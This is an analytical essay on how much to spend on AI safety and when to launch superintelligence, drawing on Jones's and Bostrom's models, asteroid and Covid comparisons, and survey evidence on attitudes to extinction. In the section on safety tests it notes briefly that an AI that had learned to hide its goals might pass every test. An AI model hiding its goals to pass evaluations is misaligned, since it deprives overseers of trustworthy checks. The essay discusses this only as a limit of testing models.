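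The correction also changes the role of future people. If the risk is 1%, optimal spending rises from zero to about 5% of GDP a year when just one future generation is counted. If the risk is 5%, living people's interests are enough to justify large spending, and counting future people only raises the amount. So whether this argument needs a premise about future generations depends on how high the risk is and how much spending can reduce it. The correction doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because they multiply lives by dollars directly.

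### How much safety a dollar buys

Both calculations depend on how much spending reduces risk, which nobody has measured. In Jones's baseline, reducing risk by the first 0.1 percentage points would cost about $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect at least as large a reduction, across several risks combined, for less than $400 billion.

Jones's curve probably underestimates how much the first few billion dollars would achieve. It implies that the first dollar is only 1.4 times as productive as the average dollar would be if a whole year's GDP were spent, whereas a young research field usually has some cheap and useful projects to fund first. Jones has also called it "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion. At $10 million per life, that sum breaks even if it lowers each American's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, which is 0.3% of a 1% risk. That is a plausible return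 on the first $100 billion, but it would be harder to achieve every year.

In a more recent paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) is far more optimistic about safety research. Gan models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to this research. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, the probability of a catastrophic loss of control falls from 25% to 14%. Gan presents this as a scenario built on judgments about risk, so it is no better evidence than Jones's baseline. But if safety research were even a hundredth as effective as Gan assumes, large spending would easily be worthwhile for living people.

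Spending could also increase the risk. Another commenter on the forum post, alarmed by the idea of a government spending $100 billion a year, noted that many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse. Safety research can also help companies build more capable systems, as Gan acknowledges. Jones's simulations allow for useless spending but not for harmful spending, which makes their average too high. The possibility of harm is a good reason to increase budgets gradually and see what the money achieves, but it is a much weaker objection to spending another $1 billion a year.

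The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI. Most of the measures experts propose would also affect development, so part of their cost would be delayed or lost benefits of AI. Jones leaves this cost out by taking income as given. Lashkari also puts total US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP in 2025, so Jones's minimum would have required a safety effort as large as all that investment. It is hard to see how anyone could have spent that much well at short notice.

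### Small risks and the death of everyone

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks to a few people at a time. EPA uses it for cuts in risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk spread over ten years is at that limit, and a 5% risk over the same period is five times the limit. Since most people don't have $10 million, they can't keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows. Jones accounts for this by assuming that each further cut in consumption reduces well-being more than the last. Shulman and Thornley have less need for such an adjustment, because their package would cut each person's risk by only about 1 in 1,800 over a decade.

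*The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that the legal scholar Richard Posner valued each life at only $50,000 when he considered the chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the planet, because what people pay to avoid a risk is not proportional to its probability. The article objects that a life "does not vary in value with the probability that it will be extinguished." At Posner's figure, the benefits in Shulman and Thornley's calculation would fall 140-fold, and their package would fail a cost-benefit test by a wide margin. But he chose that figure for an extremely improbable accident, so there is little reason to use it for a risk that many researchers put at several per cent.

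AI risk also differs from the risk of a dangerous job because people have not chosen it and it could kill everyone at once. The EPA lists both features among those that affect how people judge risks, but finds no agreement on how much an agency should adjust for them, or even whether to adjust up or down.

Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of all individuals. Jones's method treats the two as equal. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that a society should regard N deaths as at least N times as bad as one, which would make the sum of individual values a minimum. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that humanity might be more averse to extinction than each of us is to death, because having children can partly make up for individual deaths but nothing can make up for the death of everyone. That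 reason appeals partly to the continuation of humanity, so it doesn't fully apply when only the interests of living people count. In that case, the natural method is to add up what each of them would lose.

Governments actually pay much less to prevent extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but compares his figures with American spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that about $3 billion halved the risk from asteroids, lowering each American's chance of being killed over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

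Chevalier suggests that spending on asteroid defence may be low because people mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths. Her other explanation seems more likely, which is that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge and so puts little pressure on governments. She cites a survey in which 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA should not do it at all. Low spending on asteroids suggests that a favourable cost-benefit analysis won't produce a large AI safety budget by itself, though it doesn't show that spending more on asteroids would be wasteful.

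### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones checks his numbers against the 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic, since a 1% chance that everybody dies means about three times as many expected deaths as Covid-19. An earlier model by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%. But that model also relied on the value of a statistical life, so its agreement with his work on AI is not independent evidence.

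The actual 4% is better evidence of what people will sacrifice, although, as Jones admits, the pandemic was short. Covid-19 was already killing people when Americans cut back, and Lashkari notes that both the deaths and the costs were much easier to identify than with AI. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe also protects countries that paid nothing. Countries may therefore leave the spending to others, or speed up their own AI development while others hold back. Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test that counts only American lives, so it is worthwhile for the United States even if other countries free-ride. Free-riding would be a much bigger obstacle to spending several per cent of GDP.

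Lashkari also suggests a comparison with climate change, another danger that lies mostly in the future. He puts US spending on it at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. That makes spending 1% of GDP on AI risk seem less extreme, but engineers can estimate the effects of climate measures like solar panels and sea walls fairly well, and nobody can yet do that for AI safety research.

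## How much risk should living people accept to get AI's benefits sooner?

The calculations so far mostly leave out what living people would lose if safety measures delayed AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts daily deaths at 170,000, or about 62 million a year. Most of these people die of old age and disease. If advanced AI would soon cure the conditions that kill them, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million more deaths.

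That toll is about 0.76% of everyone now alive. A year's delay therefore saves more living people than it loses only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.76 percentage points. A cut of one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 16 months. In 2003, Bostrom included future people and calculated that the same cut was worth a delay of over 10 million years. Whether we count future people therefore matters far more for decisions about delay than for decisions about spending.

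### Risking extinction for growth

Before he worked on safety spending, the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ that everyone dies. When people switch it off, growth stops and the survivors keep what they have gained. The best moment to stop is when

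v(c) = g / δ

Here c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If the AI runs for another year, each person loses δ × v(c) in expectation and gains g. The best time to stop is when the two are equal.

Jones generously assumes that AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year (g), five times the usual American rate. If the yearly risk of extinction (δ) is 1%, the first year's risk is as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption, but they gain 10%, so they should switch the AI on. The value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption (v) rises from 6 as they get richer, because their lives become better and an extra dollar adds less. They should stop once v reaches 10, when the loss equals the gain.

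How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being can never pass a fixed ceiling.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Best running time | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
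|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

All of these figures assume an annual risk of 1%. If it is 2%, g/δ is 5, below the current value of 6, so people should never switch the AI on, whichever row of the table applies. Accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction thus requires both log utility and an annual risk below about 1.7%. Jones describes his two values for the annual risk as "completely made up".

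Jones also gives a good reason to doubt log utility. It implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth, which he finds unappealing. With γ at 2, average well-being today is 6 on the model's scale, which has a ceiling of 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. In a second model, where the economy grows at 2% a year without AI, he finds that infinite wealth would justify a risk of about 7% if γ is 2 and less than 3% if it is 3.

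The first model has no growth without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year after the AI is switched off. This shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15 in one case and makes it best not to run the AI at all in another.

People with different incomes would also choose differently. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones points out that an extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. By his formula, with γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would run the AI even at an annual risk of 2%, and would accept a total risk of about 10%. Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be unusually tolerant of risk. That would be a problem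 for everyone else, because people can't each choose their own level of extinction risk.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, people choose once between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it, and adoption carries a one-off risk of extinction. If AI's only benefit is raising growth to 10%, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. If AI also halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rises to 29% when γ is 2 and 26.5% when γ is 3.

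A rich person gains little from consuming more, but extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way. Extra years are also "in the same units" as the risk, since both are changes in the chance of being alive. Jones (2025) summarizes this in slides for a talk: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I."

Jones's model can be applied to people alive today, even though its planner also counts people born later. Births enter the equation only by offsetting part of the discount rate, so the results are exactly the same for living people who discount their own future by 1% a year. If they don't discount it at all, the acceptable risk rises to about 50%, because a life twice as long is then worth any risk of death below one half.

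The prospect of longer lives makes the argument for haste much harder to dismiss. Someone with ordinary attitudes to money has little reason to gamble her life on becoming richer, but she might reasonably gamble it on living much longer. Jones says his results are neither predictions nor advice, and his doubling of life expectancy is only an assumption.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom assumes much longer lives than Jones does. He treats ageing as a fatal condition and compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for it. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly accept a considerable chance of dying in surgery, because she will die anyway if she refuses.

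His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

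(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, it falls to 33%.

Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people who would die. Greenblatt estimates that this share is about half the chance of an AI takeover.

The 97% figure applies to a choice that hardly anyone faces. Almost nobody who wants to slow AI down would prefer a 97% chance of death now to a much safer launch in ten years. Bostrom thinks that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Living people therefore need to know how long to wait.

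### When to launch

In Bostrom's timing model, people can delay the launch while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

The risk of launching today is p₀, and the speed of safety progress is r. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 (2.5%) and m₁ at 1/1,400 (0.07%). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

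Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, so r is 0.223. The expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.248 / 0.0243, or about 2.04. Its natural logarithm is 0.715, and dividing by 0.223 gives a wait of 3.2 years. By then the risk has fallen to 9.8%.

In the first year of that wait, research lowers the risk by four percentage points while 2.5% of people die of other causes, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 9.8%, another year would lower it by only about two points, roughly the same as the share of people who would die of other causes, and further delay no longer helps. If the risk starts at 5%, the first year of research removes only one point, so the best choice is to launch immediately.

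The table shows the best delay in some of the other cases that Bostrom reports.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

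Launching early makes sense if safety research progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves so little. If research progresses very fast, it soon makes the launch safe, so a fairly early launch still makes sense. Long delays make sense only when the danger is great and research reduces it at a moderate pace.

The top right cell also implies that, if research can't reduce the risk at all, taking an 80% chance of universal death is better than growing old and dying. Many people would refuse that gamble, perhaps because they care about more than their own remaining years. But some of their reluctance may come from how the model values those years, which Bostrom later adjusts.

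### Discounting, risk aversion and testing

Most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, so discounting greatly reduces their value. At 3% a year, they are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years without AI are worth about 18. The now-or-never threshold then falls from 97% to 44%. The same discount rate lengthens the delay in the worked example only from 3.2 to 3.7 years, because the dangers of waiting and of launching are both near-term. If research lowers a 50% risk by just 1% a year, however, discounting changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years.

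Discounting can also favour an earlier launch. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, an impatient person wants that life to begin soon. But once the improvement is very large, making it a thousand times larger hardly changes the best launch date, because the date then depends on the person's chance of living to enjoy the improvement.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion about length of life. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once. He uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, based on studies of how people value shorter and longer lives. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the discount rate is 3%, and life after the launch is twice as good. Risk aversion then lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4, when the launch would still carry a risk of about 21%.

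That coefficient is not comparable with Jones's values of 2 and 3, which describe how people value money. The health studies asked about lifespans that people can imagine from experience, so nobody knows whether the same curve applies to a life of 1,400 years. If people's interest in extra centuries fades faster than the curve implies, they should accept less risk.

Another version of the model includes safety tests. It starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They use the results to decide whether to launch or keep working. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, passed tests let developers launch about two years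 sooner, at a slightly higher risk.

Testing improves the expected outcome in every scenario, but a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes a test four times out of five. The model also assumes that test results are independent, whereas an AI that had learned to hide its goals might pass every test.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work.

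In one scenario, AGI would normally take ten more years, during which research lowers the risk by 5% a year. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20% and society could instead build AGI at once, the best plan is to build it immediately and wait 1.3 years before deploying it, when the risk would be about 10%.

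Bostrom summarizes this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He presents it as a possible practical implication, not a policy recommendation, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also says that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He is working out what follows from one part of a more complicated morality.

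The strategy depends heavily on the burst of progress after AGI arrives. That burst is plausible, since a system is hard to test before it exists, but Bostrom chose its size and length by judgment. The strategy also requires someone to hold back a finished and extremely valuable product for more than a year. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves whoever is ahead little time to pause alone.

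### How many people would die waiting?

A more serious problem is that the timing model assumes 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the 0.76% that Bostrom's own daily figure implies.

The gap arises because he assumes that everyone faces the same risk of death every year. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts many of the deaths too early, since most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The timing of deaths hardly affects the choice between now and never, which depends only on total years, but it matters a great deal for a delay of a few years. Anyone who survives the delay gets the 1,400-year life however old she is, so the loss from waiting depends on how many people die during the wait.

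The next table puts lower death rates into Bostrom's formula and leaves everything else unchanged. The last two columns are recalculations, not his results. The 1% column accounts for people now alive getting older during the delay.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | 2.5% die each year (Bostrom) | 1% | 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 20% | no delay | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 8.6 years | 11.3 years |
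| 20%, falling by 20% | 3.2 years | 7.2 years | 8.5 years |
| 50%, falling by 20% | 7.3 years | 11.3 years | 12.6 years |

In the example above, the best delay more than doubles, to between seven and eight and a half years, and the risk at launch falls from 9.8% to 3% or 4%. In the second row, the best delay rises from eight months to roughly a decade. These delays are long by AI industry standards, and they follow from counting only people alive today and assuming that AI can make them live for 1,400 years.

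Bostrom could reply that people who wait also face nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a good superintelligence might prevent. But even if every catastrophe in Shulman and Thornley's 1.85%-per-decade estimate killed everyone, the annual death rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, which the 1% column roughly covers. He also argues that AI systems just short of AGI might make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make bioweapons. This is a better reason for haste, although it applies mainly to a pause late in development.

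The lower death rate doesn't change the advice to reach AGI quickly. In the scenario with the ten-year wait, about 89% of people now alive would live through the launch if AGI were built at once and then paused for 1.3 years, compared with 86% if it were built over the full ten years and then paused. But the difference is small, and it disappears if safety research before AGI lowers the risk by 10% a year instead of 5%.

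The argument for haste remains strong for people who think the danger is low. The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and eliminating that risk would justify a delay of only about six months. For someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and thinks research could lower the risk by a fifth each year, the best delay is at least four or five years. So even people who count only the living may reach very different conclusions about delay because they disagree about the risk.

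### Who gains from an early launch?

An average also hides a conflict between old and young. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, she should wait no more than about six months. By the same formula, a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying before 40 is only about 2%, should wait more than two decades, until the risk from AI is close to 0.1%.

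Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and the old and sick are also less able to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer expected years left on average. He thinks concern for relatives doesn't clearly change the result, since young people who want to save their parents balance grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake.

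The opposite conclusion follows if a life is complete at about 70 years, because the old would then gain little from living longer, while the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks we confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

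That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle who should have priority. Bostrom gives priority to people with the worst prospects before the launch. It could instead go to those whose lives turn out worst. A failed launch would kill every child on Earth, and a child who dies at five has had far less life than someone who dies at 80 while waiting for the launch. On this view, priority to the worse off is a strong reason for caution.

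The argument from poverty also assumes that the benefits would reach the poor. Bostrom accepts that a high price could make it hard for longevity treatments developed without superintelligence to have a significant effect worldwide. Superintelligence might make treatment cheap, but whoever controlled the superintelligence would still have to share the benefits.

### Would AI bring much longer lives, and would only AI do so?

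Both Jones's higher figures and Bostrom's case for haste depend on AI extending life. If AI only made people richer, Jones's lower figures would apply, and people with ordinary attitudes to money would accept a risk of about 2% to 5%.

Bostrom's model unrealistically assumes that everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as the launch succeeds. He himself expects AI systems just short of AGI to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A superintelligence could shorten this process, but it would still have to learn how treatments affect human bodies over time.

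The best launch date changes little if the therapies are slow to arrive. In the worked example, still using Bostrom's death rate, the best delay would rise only from 3.2 to 3.3 years if the therapies took 20 years to arrive after a successful launch. This is because postponing the launch by a year also postpones the therapies by a year, however long they take.

The length of the extra life matters much more. If superintelligence added 20 years instead of 1,360, the best delay would rise to eight years. But even a small chance of the longer life undoes most of that increase. With a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of no extra life, the best delay is 4.2 years. The very long life dominates the expected value even when it is unlikely, much as the largest possible futures dominate longtermist estimates. A reader who distrusts the longtermist argument for that reason has the same reason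 to be wary of this one.

The models' results also depend on the assumption that medicine won't greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom's figure of 40 more years without superintelligence allows for no improvement in life expectancy during the lifetimes of people now alive. If there is instead a 50% chance that ordinary medicine would eventually give them the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence rises to 720 years, and the now-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 49%. The prospect of a very long life then also becomes a reason for caution, because a failed launch would destroy it.

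Bostrom writes that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of us would still be alive. In one of his scenarios, AGI already exists and carries a 50% risk. If the death rate fell to its lowest level before the launch, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

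However, he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although few things would change his results more. In the forum discussion, he says that longevity research has made slow progress so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The slow progress is a fair reason not to count on a breakthrough. But if weaker AI can speed up the research, people might get some of the medical benefits without the most dangerous systems. Delaying those systems would then lead to fewer deaths than the full daily death toll suggests.

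The case for spending on safety remains just as strong, because faster safety research both shortens the wait and lowers the risk at launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and 0.76% of people die each year. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula says it is best to launch after 11.3 years, when the risk is 6%. If more money raised that rate to 50% a year, the best launch date would come seven years sooner, at a risk of 1%.

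## Do life-expectancy models capture what living people care about?

Bostrom measures how well people fare by the length and quality of their lives. Many critics replied that people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, an objection that does not appeal to trillions of future lives.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but replied that AI could explain the world to people who already don't understand most technology. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside for possible future work.

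That last answer leaves a gap, because a woman's wish that humanity outlast her is one of her own preferences, just like her wish to see her daughter grow up. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made this point and compared Bostrom's perspective to that of a sociopath who will kill others to stay alive. The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom's models give every living person equal weight.

Habryka's other argument is better. He applied the same reasoning to earlier generations. Suppose people in 1800 could have taken a gamble with a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life and a 90% chance of killing everyone. The gamble offers 140 years on average, far more than they had left, so under Bostrom's simplest model they should have taken it. Most of us find that appalling. We may object for the sake of the people of 1800, most of whom would surely have refused, or for the sake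 of everyone born since, but a case that counts only people alive at the time can use only the first objection.

### Would people take the gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom thinks hardly anyone would risk dying from AI for the prospect of a much longer life. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects her to reject 95%, 20% and even 1%, and to find the question absurd. A defender of the models could say that people are confused about what they really want. Haggstrom does not oppose all paternalism, but he opposes taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people very long lives.

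His prediction is a plausible guess. People might refuse because they don't believe the offer, in which case better evidence could change their minds, or because they care little about extra centuries. Another LessWrong reader wrote that only a scattered minority wants radically longer lives, and asked which version of the model fits everybody else.

Bostrom's formula can be adapted to people who don't want to live for centuries. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, and that AI improves life without extending it. The best delay is then about six years if life becomes twice as good, and about eleven if it becomes a fifth better. These people can therefore still have a reason to want advanced AI, but the reason is weaker unless AI would greatly improve their lives.

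The models also assume that life after a successful launch is worth living. A reader called cousin_it thought this was the main mistake, because if a few powerful people align AI to themselves, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone replied that servitude has no economic purpose once machines do everything better, and was told that powerful people also enjoy dominating others.

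Averaging gives little weight to the danger of a long, miserable life. Suppose one successful launch in ten leads to 1,400 years that are as bad as the good years would be good. The highest acceptable risk of extinction in Bostrom's now-or-never model then falls only from 97.1% to 96.4%. Many people would surely give the prospect of centuries of misery more weight than that.

### When a good average leaves nearly everyone dead

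The risk in Bostrom's models can also be read as the share of people who die, so one commenter asked readers to imagine a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and lets the other 3% live 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost everybody would call the certain killing of 97% monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could rebuild.

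Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technological progress continue. That is fair, since much of the horror of the lottery comes from picturing deliberate killing. But the commenter's point still holds if we compare two accidents, because most people would rather an accident kill a third of humanity than run a one-in-three risk of an accident killing everyone.

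The commenter also showed that launching can be optimal in Bostrom's timing model even when the risk is high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch comes when it is still 32%. With a more realistic death rate of 1% a year, the same formula gives a wait of about 23 years and a risk of 15% at launch, which is still far above what societies tolerate from any other technology.

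Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes such numbers look more normal than they are. If 1,000 heart patients have an operation with a 15% risk of death, about 150 die and 850 survive. With the launch of a superintelligence, either everyone would live or everyone would die. Each person's own chance of death is the same in both cases, so the difference matters only to people who care about more than their own survival, such as those who want their children or their country to outlive them.

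Average life expectancy can also rise while most people's life expectancy falls. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 billionaires got the long lives. The average would rise by about four hours, so the model would not justify much risk. But if one person in ten got the treatments and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. Even a launch with a 50% risk would then raise the average from 40 years to 88, while cutting life expectancy from 40 years to 20 for the nine people in ten who don't get the treatments.

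### Dying parents and future grandchildren

Bostrom suggests that concern for older and younger relatives might "total up to roughly a wash". We can test this with the case of a woman of 45 who has an 80-year-old mother and a 10-year-old daughter. The risk again starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, and a successful launch would give all three the same long life. If the woman cares only about herself, she should wait about nine years. If she cares about all three equally, she should wait just under four, because her mother is much more likely than the others to die during the wait. So for people with old parents, concern for living relatives can be a reason to launch sooner. The mother would want to launch within six months for herself, but if she loves the other two as much as herself, she should also wait about four years.

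The best delay is longer when people care about relatives who are not yet born. If the woman hopes for two grandchildren and gives them the same weight as the others, her best delay rises to between five and six years. Nothing offsets this increase, because an earlier launch cannot help relatives who have already died, while a failed launch would prevent all later generations. Haggstrom similarly objects that Bostrom discusses concern for others only among people alive today, which leaves out Haggstrom's own concern for future generations.

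So Bostrom is roughly right about living relatives, and may understate how much dying parents matter to middle-aged people. But he would be wrong to conclude that people's attachments to others make no difference.

### Scheffler's two thought experiments

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people depend on the future of humanity more than they realise. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. In his doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler expects that most people would still be deeply distressed and would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for example, would have little reason to start work that could help patients only in fifty years.

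Part of this distress would be for loved ones who die in the collision. Scheffler therefore adds an infertility scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no more babies are born but everyone now alive lives out a natural life. He still expects widespread apathy and despair. Yet we already know that everyone now alive will die, and we carry on calmly enough. Scheffler concludes that in some ways the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

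In replies published in the same book, Harry Frankfurt argued that friendship, music and many other things would keep their value even if humanity had no future, and Susan Wolf thought that people might find new purpose in comforting and caring for one another. These are good reasons to expect less despair than Scheffler does. But he needs only the weaker claim that people would lose a lot, and it is hard to believe that most adults' lives would be as good as before in a world without children.

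Scheffler's argument does not need a longtermist premise. Although it concerns people who do not yet exist, it rests on what living people value, so the loss belongs in L, the term for what living people would lose. It also doesn't depend on how many people the future could contain. A cancer researcher can find their work worthwhile if there will be a few more generations of patients, without 10¹⁴ future lives. Scheffler discusses the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, a scene that is funny because the end is billions of years away.

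The two ideas also differ in scale. If every living person valued humanity's survival as much as her own life, L would double. Counting all the future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's mammal-species scenario would multiply the total by more than ten thousand.

Scheffler's argument fits some AI disasters better than others. People in the infertility scenario spend decades knowing that humanity is ending, and they despair. If AI killed everyone in a day, nobody would live through that despair. The end of humanity would then be an extra loss for the victims only if someone can be worse off because something she cared about fails, even if she never finds out. That seems right for a mother whose children die an hour after she does, but people who think only experiences matter will disagree.

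The argument applies most directly to a slow ending, in which AI leaves everyone alive but no new generation follows. A model that counts only years of life would show no loss. The argument also affects how we judge Parfit's case of a childless generation that lives for a thousand years, because those people might find that their long lives had lost much of their point.

### What people say about extinction

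Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how people compare extinction with a disaster that humanity survives. They randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. The control group ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second gap as finding extinction uniquely bad.

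The other groups answered the same questions with one change. The researchers also repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans.

| What participants considered | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
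| People die, and survival would lead to a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

The 23% may understate how many people care about much beyond the deaths themselves, because participants counted toward it only if they valued the future very highly. The first gap is the death of 80% of humanity, and the second is the death of the other 20% plus the loss of the future. To call the second greater, a participant must think that the future matters more than the lives of 60% of everyone alive, or nearly five billion people. A participant who values it at four billion lives would count among the other 77%.

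The third row is close to Scheffler's infertility scenario, but supports him only modestly. Removing the deaths doubled the proportion in Britain, but in the United States the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. The last row is weak evidence about ordinary attachments, because it describes a world without war, crime or sadness. The fourth row is more informative. Participants were reminded only that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and the proportion in the British group was half, including any who would have answered the same way without the reminder.

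*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of studies, asked people why extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first two support the view that living people care about what comes after them. But only about two-thirds of participants in the United States and China called extinction within the next century bad at all, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. Some of those answers are hard to take literally, since most participants imagined a catastrophe that kills everyone painfully.

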